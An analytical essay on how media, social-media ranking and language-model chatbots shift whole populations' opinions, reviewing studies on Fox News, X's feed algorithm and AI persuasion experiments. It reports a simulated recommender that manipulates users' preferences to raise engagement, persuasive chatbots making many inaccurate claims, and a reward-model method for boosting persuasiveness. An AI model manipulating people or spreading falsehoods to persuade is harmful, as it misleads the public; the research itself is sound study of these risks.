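Votes are easy to count accurately, but they are an indirect measure of values because they also depend on the candidates and the economy. The number of children a woman has is a more direct measure, since it reflects what she wants from life. But it also depends on income and access to contraception, and the Brazilian census didn't ask about attitudes.

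The Indian survey comes closest to showing a change in values. *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of a working paper, reports that villagers with cable named fewer situations in which a husband may beat his wife and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. The judgement about beating covers many situations, as a value does. Few people would call this change corruption, but the average view would have moved just as readily if the programmes had taught the opposite.

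However, survey answers can change because people have learned which answers sound respectable. An experiment in Rwanda by the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck measured people's own beliefs separately from their perceptions of social norms. For a year, some communities listened to a radio soap opera about reconciliation between two hostile villages, while others listened to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed listeners' ideas of what other people approve of, and some of their behaviour, but did little to change their own beliefs. Jensen and Oster's villagers may likewise have changed their own beliefs less than their ideas of what other people accept.

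### Whether opposed groups respond alike

If some people move towards a message and others react against it, the changes can cancel out in the average. A 1979 experiment suggested that this might be common. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mix of evidence for and against it, and both sides said they had become more convinced of their original view.

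The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that such reactions are very rare. He draws on many survey experiments that randomly assigned some people to see an argument or evidence about a policy and others to see nothing. Opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, moved a little in the direction of the message, by similar amounts. When Coppock and Andrew Guess ran a new version of the death penalty experiment, randomly assigning which evidence people saw, the two sides did not move apart.

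If this is right, such messages produce a common shift without convergence. Susceptibility is positive and roughly equal on both sides, so nothing cancels.

These experiments mostly measure views on particular policies soon after people see a message, and the researchers choose who sees it. Outside experiments, people choose what they see, and Martin and Yurukoglu's model suggests that this can turn much of a common shift in views into polarization. They simulated 10,000 viewers who had access to CNN, Fox News and MSNBC for ten years. When viewers preferred channels near their own politics, the population split into a left-wing and a right-wing cluster, and a standard measure of polarization rose by about 2.5%. Without that preference, the population stayed in one cluster and its extremes shrank, but the whole distribution moved to the right because Fox was further from the centre than its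 rivals and so influenced viewers more.

It didn't remove the shift altogether. The table gives the model's estimates of how much watching three more minutes of Fox a week would have raised different people's chance of voting Republican, in percentage points.

| Viewer | 2000 | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Democrat | 0.61 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Centrist | 0.42 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Typical Republican | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

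Fox would have had the largest effect on the people who least liked its politics, because typical Republicans were already close to its position. In the model, everyone has the same tendency to move towards what they watch, so these figures can't show whether anyone reacts against Fox.

In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN instead. Compared with Fox viewers who weren't paid to switch, they came to hold different beliefs about the month's events and changed some of their political attitudes, usually in a moderate direction. The rival channel did influence committed viewers, but they had to be paid to watch it, and the changes largely faded after the payments ended.

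### The case for minimal effects

Many political scientists doubt that the media change many votes. This view dates back to Paul Lazarsfeld's surveys of American voters in the 1940s, which found that campaigns mostly strengthened existing preferences. Kalla and Broockman supported it in 2018 by combining 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months before the vote, but the effect had faded by election day. They did better when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had put great effort into identifying voters it could win over.

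This is strong evidence about leaflets, calls and visits late in a campaign, when voters know the candidates' parties and have heard from both sides. It is weaker evidence about a channel that people watch for years, because regular broadcasts can sustain a change in opinion even if each one has a small effect that fades. If a channel moves its viewers by 0.1 points a week and a tenth of the accumulated effect wears off every week, the effect levels off at 1 point, where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, and stays there for as long as people keep watching. A researcher who tested a single week's viewing would find an effect of 0.1 points, which would fall to about 0.04 two months later.

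Effects that matter in a large population can also be too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. An experiment would need about 1.7 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 percentage points in a close vote. The natural experiments can detect smaller effects because they use the votes of whole towns, but a small difference between towns that has nothing to do with television could produce a result of the same size. DellaVigna and Kaplan's checks on earlier elections make this less likely but don't rule it out.

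Media effects also fade less in some cases than in others. Italian towns that received Mediaset a few years before others still voted differently from them more than twenty years later, even though everyone had the same channels by then. Exposure during childhood may have lasting effects that a month of news does not have.

### From one channel to a whole population

DellaVigna and Kaplan's figures allow a step-by-step conversion from viewers to a national shift. Fox was available in about 35% of households in 2000. Where it was available, about 12.7% of people watched it who otherwise wouldn't have. Among viewers who wouldn't already have voted Republican, it persuaded about 3.4% to do so, on the lower of their two main estimates. The national shift is roughly the product:

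0.35 × 0.127 × 0.034 ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15 points

The correction for turnout is so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference here. A stricter definition of a viewer also makes little difference to the result. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour in a week lowers the extra audience from 12.7% to 3.7% but raises the share persuaded from 3.4% to 11.6%, so the product is almost the same.

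The shift is proportional to the audience. The extra viewers in this calculation were about 4.4% of the population (0.35 × 0.127). If Fox had persuaded a larger audience at the same rate, the national shift would have been as follows.

| Extra viewers, as a share of the population | Shift in the national vote |
|---|---|
| 4.4% | 0.15 points |
| 10% | 0.33 points |
| 25% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 1.7 points |

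The rate might change as the audience grows, because a channel's first viewers may be easier or harder to persuade than later ones. With DellaVigna and Kaplan's higher estimate, the shift for the actual audience rises to a little over 0.2 points.

A shift of 0.15 points is tiny for any one person, but large compared with the error that remains when independent errors average out across an electorate of 100 million. Even if every voter had tossed a coin, the result would typically have been within about 0.005 points of an even split. Fox's effect was thirty times that, which is the error expected if only about 110,000 people had tossed coins. The model's estimate of 6.34 points for 2008 matches the error expected from only 62 people. Both comparisons treat the whole shift as a distortion, although some viewers may have learned something true.

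Such a shift changes a majority decision only when the vote is close. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News shifted about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000, and thought this was likely to have been decisive. George W. Bush won Florida, which settled the election, by 537 votes.

The conversion for Mediaset uses years of exposure instead of audience share. Towns with an early signal had Mediaset for about three years longer than other towns, so each year added about 0.28 points. By 1990, Italians had received Mediaset for about five and a half years on average, which gives a national shift of 1.54 points in 1994. The calculation assumes that every extra year has the same effect, which Durante and colleagues acknowledge is a substantial assumption.

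Rival channels reduce these shifts but don't reliably cancel them. Fox had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. MSNBC adopted a more liberal slant around 2006, but Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that this changed the Republican vote by only 0.09 points in 2008, compared with 6.34 for Fox. MSNBC had fewer viewers, and its position was close to CNN's.

Common ownership would allow much larger shifts. In their model, switching CNN from its most pro-Republican to its most pro-Democratic slant would have moved the 2008 vote by 18.6 points, and the same switch at Fox would have moved it by 15.7. An owner of CNN, Fox and MSNBC could have moved it by 28.9 points. An owner who chose the slant that gains the most votes would lose some viewers.

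## Recommender systems as a shared influence

Billions of people use social media, and a handful of companies decide how their feeds work, so recommender systems could move a whole population in the same direction. How this could happen is less obvious than with Fox News, which sends the same programmes to all its viewers, because a recommender system puts together a different feed for each user.

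### How a ranking system works

When someone opens a social media app, the software collects posts it could show, predicts how likely that person is to respond to each one, gives each post a score based on those predictions and sorts the posts by score. Companies call these responses engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would repost a tweet, reply to it, watch its video or stay on it for at least two minutes. Reports from 2021 describe TikTok making similar predictions about likes, comments and the time a user would spend on each video.

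In a simple version, the score is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the predicted chance of one kind of response and each w is the weight the company gives it. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An angry political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65, so it goes first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 2, the photo scores 0.22 and the political post 0.17, and the order reverses. The predictions are personal but the weights are the same for everyone, so one decision about them can reorder every feed on the platform.

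Ranking by engagement treats engagement as evidence of what people want. Many platforms also ask users directly, through short surveys or a "show less" button, but these answers are scarce and engagement still has the most influence on the ranking.

### A shared algorithm without shared content

Two people who use the same recommender system may see entirely different content, because it shows gardening to a gardener and boxing to a boxing fan. The number of people who use a system is therefore a poor guide to how strongly their errors are correlated. If ranking moves left-wing users further left and an equal number of right-wing users equally far to the right, the average does not change.

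People can move together without reading the same posts. Suppose a system puts the angriest posts first, so that a left-wing user sees angry left-wing posts, a right-wing user sees angry right-wing ones, and both become less willing to compromise. Their shifts on a left-to-right scale may cancel in the average, but the average willingness to compromise falls.

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured the same kinds of post for different users. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown to each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which ones the algorithm had chosen. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents,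 by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. This held for users on the left and on the right.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological list, but they liked its political tweets less. The posts that kept them engaged were therefore not always posts they wanted to see. Ranking by what they said they wanted reduced the anger and mostly removed hostility to their own side, but left hostility to the other side about as common as before.

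A ranking can also favour one political side. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that X's algorithm chose in 2023 with the same users' chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed had a higher conservative share of political posts, both for Democrats (9.3% rather than 5.4%) and for Republicans and independents (54.2% rather than 52.4%). It also showed posts from news organizations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often.

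X's algorithm may also show people more of the same posts. The posts it chose averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds. If a smaller number of very popular posts fills more of everyone's feed, the platform becomes a little more like a broadcaster.

### Creators who write for the ranking

People who want an audience learn what the ranking promotes and produce more of it. If angry posts reach more people, a politician or journalist has a reason to write angrier ones. Researchers have both predicted and observed such changes, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). These changes also affect people who never use the algorithmic feed, because a chronological feed is made of the same posts. A politician who learns to write angrily online may also speak that way on television.

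### Making users easier to predict

A system could also raise engagement by changing what users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user chooses as another list, xₜ. The engagement it produces is uₜ·xₜ, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, so it is large when the item suits the user. A system built for long-term engagement tries to maximize

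u₁·x₁ + u₂·x₂ + … + u_T·x_T

Each term uses the preferences the user has at that moment, and the sum does not depend on how the user came to have them. If a system replaced all of someone's preferences with ones that were easier to satisfy, its score would rise. Some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones.

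People who choose predictably are also easier to satisfy. In the model, when all items are equally common, the chance that a user picks an item is proportional to e^(βu·x), where β measures how consistently the user follows their own preferences. If someone must choose between an item that suits them perfectly (u·x = 1) and one that doesn't suit them at all (u·x = 0), they pick the suitable item 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4. Raising β from 1 to 4 would yield about a third more engagement from the same two items.

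Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences started close together, with some preferences leading to more predictable choices than others. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. One recommender maximized immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to maximize long-run engagement, and it drove the users' preferences to a single region far from where they began. The table shows how the same choices score under three sets of preferences: those users had when they chose, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

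| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users were choosing things that had no value by their original preferences. Carroll and colleagues then added the last two columns to what the system maximized. This penalizes the system for moving people away from preferences that the designers had some reason to trust. The penalty reduced engagement somewhat and prevented most of the shift. Carroll and colleagues don't claim to know which changes in preference are good, and the penalty would also discourage some harmless ones.

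The shift in the simulated users' preferences followed from the recommender's objective, without anyone choosing its direction. Averaging the users' final preferences would have reproduced the shift. But the researchers had designed the environment to reward manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulation of this kind happens on real platforms.

### The 2020 election experiments

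Researchers can test how ranking affects real people by changing the feeds of a randomly chosen group. The best-known trials took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both platforms. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

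Two other trials changed Facebook's feed without removing the ranking. One took out reshared posts and also found no detectable effect on attitudes. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced what 23,377 people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. People saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other side, but the change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

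The estimates were precise, so they are good evidence that a few months of these changes had little effect on those users. The changes lasted from 24 September to 23 December, but Cunningham (2023) points out that the researchers surveyed people's attitudes before the trials ended. After the election, Facebook also made temporary emergency changes to its feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with an unusual version of the algorithm.

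### Experiments on X

Later researchers found effects by changing feeds in other ways. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked posts that expressed at least four. These made up about a tenth of the average feed. The trial had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed feeds only in the last seven. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2025.

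People who saw fewer of the marked posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more of them rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, and the first figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06. Piccardi and colleagues found that the effects did not differ significantly between the parties.

Such a change doesn't cancel out in an average, even though the two parties dislike different people. Suppose the parties are the same size, and everyone's rating of the opposing party falls by 2.48 degrees while ratings of their own party stay the same. The average rating of each party then falls by 1.24 degrees, so an AI that served the average would serve a population with a lower opinion of both parties.

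Unlike Piccardi and colleagues, who tested a ranking of their own design, Gauthier and colleagues tested the one X used. They paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants had used the algorithmic feed before the trial and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

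Among the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on several current issues.

| Opinion | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities matching those of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Negative towards the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

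On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. People who had been using the algorithm and switched it off didn't move back. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one.

The effect may have lasted because people followed new accounts. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may be why the Facebook trial found no effect when it switched the algorithm off. They can't rule out another explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the survey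 didn't measure.

The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The average would still move right if only those two groups shifted. If a tenth of a country's adults responded as these users did, the national share of people who found the investigations unacceptable would rise by about half a percentage point (0.1 × 5.5). The effect is probably smaller for people who rarely use X, and the trial covered one platform in one summer. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, opinions on current issues may change quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

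### A longer trial on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer experiment from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension gave each person either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from 95 credible sources of different political leanings, and a third was designed to find posts that both Democrats and Republicans would value.

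Taken together, the alternatives reduced dislike of the other party by 0.027 standard deviations. They narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, which Stray and colleagues compare to two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. All five alternatives reduced dislike in the estimates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant individually. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

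The effect was small, and the trial found no effect on seven of its ten main outcomes, including knowledge of the news and support for political violence. The alternative rankings also made people's experience of the platforms a little worse. They reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but raised it on X by 0.32, so a company wouldn't always lose users' time by changing its ranking. The trial changed only part of what each person saw, because the extension worked only on computers and most people use social media on their phones.

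### What a control group leaves out

All these trials compare people whose feeds the researchers changed with people whose feeds they left alone. Both groups live in the same society, and this limits what the comparison can find. Write d for the effect that a ranked feed has on the person who reads it, and s for the effect on that person of everyone else's feeds being ranked. Someone with a ranked feed has moved by d + s. Someone whom researchers have moved to a chronological feed has still moved by s, because they read posts by people who write for the ranking, talk to friends who use it and vote for politicians who have adapted to it. The difference between the groups is

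(d + s) − s = d

Suppose ranking has moved a whole population by 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from people's own feeds and 2.5 from everyone else's. A perfect trial would measure only the 0.5. Recruiting more participants would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 3. In terms of the earlier model, if the control group has also received most of the shared influence z, comparing against it removes most of z from the estimate.

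The same problem arises inside companies. In the blog post *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, squidgetx (2023), a former employee of a social media company, recalls an internal report presented as proof that ranking was good for users. The test behind it switched ranking off for a small share of users for a few weeks, and those users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts. But nearly everyone else was still posting for a ranked feed, so the test compared two ways of reading those posts and couldn't show what people would write if nobody's feed were ranked.

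Time is a further difficulty, because a person who switches to a chronological feed for three months keeps the habits, friendships and followed accounts built up over years. Kevin Munger, who writes about social science research, argued that even the very large 2020 study could not change the platform's past or its effects on the people who create its content. He objected to headlines saying that Facebook might not have ruined politics, and to treating "no effect" as the default answer when an experiment can't answer the question.

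Stray and colleagues also say that their design can't estimate what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. They expect a larger effect, because less hostile users tend to share less hostile posts and because creators would adapt. Trials in which people leave a platform get a little closer to the full effect because they remove the followed accounts as well as the ranking, but the people who leave still live among people who use the platform. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 study.

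None of this is evidence that s is large. An effect that a trial can't detect may be zero or even have the opposite sign to d. If creators respond to the ranking with angrier posts, some readers may become angrier, while others may lose interest in politics or turn to calmer sources.

The small direct effects also limit how much conversation between friends could increase s, because people can pass on only the changes they have undergone. If ranking directly moves people by 0.1 points, and each change causes a further change half as large in the people around them, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2 points. For conversation alone to turn a tiny direct effect into a large one, people would have to pass on nearly all of every change. Adaptation by creators has no such limit, since it alters the posts themselves. But those posts still have to change readers' minds, and the Facebook trials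 substantially altered what people read without a measurable effect on their attitudes. A decade of altered posts might have a larger effect than three months did, but nobody has shown this.

An experiment that gave different rankings to whole communities would capture more of s, just as comparing whole towns captured what Fox News viewers passed on to their neighbours. It would still miss part of s, because friendships and popular accounts cross town and national borders. The platform company would have to run the experiment, because a browser extension changes only what its own user sees.

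## AI systems instructed to persuade

A recommender system can only arrange posts that someone has already written. A chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, writes a new argument for each person and replies to their objections, and its operator can tell it which conclusion to argue for. In the model of shared error, the operator chooses the direction of z. If every copy of the chatbot has the same instruction, millions of private conversations push people toward the same conclusion.

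How far AI systems instructed to persuade move the average depends on how much one conversation changes a person, how long the change lasts and how many people have such conversations. Researchers have good measurements of the first, a few of the second and almost none of the third.

### The effect of one conversation

In the largest experiments so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults online. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position from a politically balanced set of 707, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

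The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's views by an average of 9.4 points across versions of the experiment. People who had initially disagreed with the position moved by 15.2 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked more than 2,300 people to chat with a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They published the results in *Nature* in December 2025 as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), about six minutes with the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The health website The Doctor Will See You Now reports that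 this was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

The pro-Trump bot had a smaller effect on Harris voters, which the same website puts at 1.5 points and Smithsonian Magazine at more than two. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, bots moved voters by about ten points. Americans had already heard years of argument about Trump, which may be why they moved less.

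### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and his colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight strategies. Several came from psychology, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction.

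The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, strategy and training would move people by 15.9 points, 6.5 more than average, and make 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about 5 of those 6.5 points.

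Training also makes models more persuasive, as Dai feared when he pointed out that an attacker can easily measure success. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points among freely available models, but only about 0.6 among the most advanced commercial ones. Anyone with modest computing power could copy the method. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, from about 6 points to 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that was far more expensive to build.

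The general training that companies give their models can affect persuasiveness more than size does. Two versions of GPT-4o, of about the same size but released several months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimate that a model built with ten times the computing power of the largest current ones would gain only 1.6 points.

Many people have worried most about personalization, in which the model adapts its arguments to what it knows about someone, but this added only 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to American readers were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This is a problem for averaging. If persuasion depended on each person's particular weaknesses, it might lead people into different errors, but generic arguments that work about as well can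 lead many people into the same error.

People still differ in how much their opinions change. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message from a chatbot. About half barely changed their minds. The others shifted a lot early in the conversation and then drifted partway back. In the earlier notation, bᵢ varies widely between people, but its average stays above zero.

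### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but the most persuasive combinations were less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The system estimated to be most persuasive would get nearly 30% of its claims wrong.

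False claims don't seem to be inherently more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the British experiments and the *Nature* study, told Science News. A likelier explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

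People are poor at noticing when a conversation partner makes false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people after each conversation whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

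The mistakes can also favor one side. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the *Nature* study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) discuss AI models as political actors. Nature Asia quotes their worry that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know", even when the models are instructed to be truthful. A model that argues with millions of people can pass on the same gaps in knowledge to all of them.

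### Against expert persuaders

The 2026 experiments compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The table gives each group's effect on British people's policy views, in points, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

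| Persuader | Effect |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

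In a further experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

### How long the change lasts

In 2025, the researchers contacted people again a month after they talked with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month among the American participants in the *Nature* study.

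In September 2026, Hackenburg and his colleagues contacted the participants in the later experiments too. The 2,782 people who rated the policies again had talked with their persuader a median of ten months earlier.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The AI's 1.9 is probably a real effect, although the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3. Four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to charity.

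These figures don't fit a steady rate of forgetting. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the follow-up found 14%. Perhaps most of the change fades within weeks and a small part stays. But the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and topics, so the comparison is rough.

### Moral judgements

A small experiment suggests that chatbots can also change moral judgements, which are closer to values than opinions about policy are. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. The participants rated the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of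 the conversations the chatbot tried to change their rating, and in the others it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

The chatbot argued for leniency on acts that a person had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. Of the 47 people who answered again two weeks later, 26 had discussed acts of both kinds with it. Their high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.1 straight after the conversation and 7.0 after two weeks. Their low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed.

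Teng and colleagues say the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants rated the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one. The researchers take this as a sign that people didn't notice the influence, although it is an indirect test.

People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whether or not anyone has argued with them, and this could also explain the result. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the other side of the midpoint, the tendency would look like persuasion. The steady average of about 5.4 for the other acts doesn't rule this out, because high ratings falling and low ratings rising would leave it unchanged. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. Views on how severely to punish the acts changed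 less consistently, which is odd if the participants had adopted new values.

The effect, if real, is convergence rather than a common shift. The gap between the high and low ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. But the chatbot's instructions produced that pattern, and an operator who wanted a common shift would only have to tell it to argue for leniency every time.

### From one conversation to a population

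The experiments measure the effect on people who had the conversation. The effect on a whole population is

common shift = effect of one conversation × share of people reached × share of those who engage × fraction that lasts

Suppose a campaign offers a political chatbot to 30% of a country's adults. One in twenty of them talks with it for as long as the people in the experiments did, and each moves by 10 points. After a month, 40% of the effect remains:

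10 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.06 points

The 10 and the 0.40 come from experiments. The other two numbers are guesses, because nobody has measured how many people would choose to hold such a conversation. The result depends heavily on them, as the table shows. The table's last column assumes that 14% of the effect remains, as in the 2026 follow-up.

| Adults who have the conversation | Shift straight after | After one month | After ten months |
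|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (the campaign above) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 10 | 4 | 1.4 |

To move the average by one point for a month, an operator would need a quarter of all adults to take part. A party's own chatbot is unlikely to attract that many, but a company that already has a popular assistant could do so much more easily. A later section covers how many people each model reaches.

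A shift of 0.06 points is too small for any opinion poll to detect. But if people's independent errors are about 20 points, it is as large as the expected error from averaging only about 110,000 people, the same number as for Fox News in 2000. A shift of 0.8 points is as large as the expected error from averaging about 600.

### Reasons to expect less

The participants had agreed to take part, and researchers paid them, excluded those who failed an attention test and gave the rest nothing else to do. Outside a study, someone may close the window after two lines. People in the 2025 experiments could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, so many must have found the conversation interesting. But they had already sat down to take a survey, and Hackenburg and his colleagues expect long, factual conversations to be hard to arrange elsewhere.

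Results for human persuaders give some idea of how much to discount the experimental results. In the 2026 experiments, canvassers and members of the public shifted opinions by 5 to 7 points. But when Kalla and Broockman combined field experiments, they found that real campaigns had about zero effect on votes in general elections. The difference is partly that party loyalty is stronger than a view on one policy. It must also be partly that voters outside a study hear from both sides and soon forget, as voters who talk with an AI would too.

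The *Nature* study suggests that two parties with equally good chatbots and equal audiences would only partly cancel each other out. Suppose half of voters support each candidate, and everyone talks with the other side's bot. Trump voters move 3.9 points towards Harris and Harris voters move 1.5 points towards Trump, so the average moves 1.2 points towards Harris. If two-thirds of that shift fades within a month, 0.4 points remain.

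Opposing efforts to persuade also cancel out only if both sides have equally good tools. If one side has an AI and the other has human canvassers, the side with the AI keeps most of its advantage. If both sides rent the same model, its maker could still favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for, as Hackenburg and his colleagues point out. And two chatbots that disagree about a tax could each leave people believing false things about the economy. Their effects on opinions about the tax would cancel out, but an AI that served these people would still be working from worse information.

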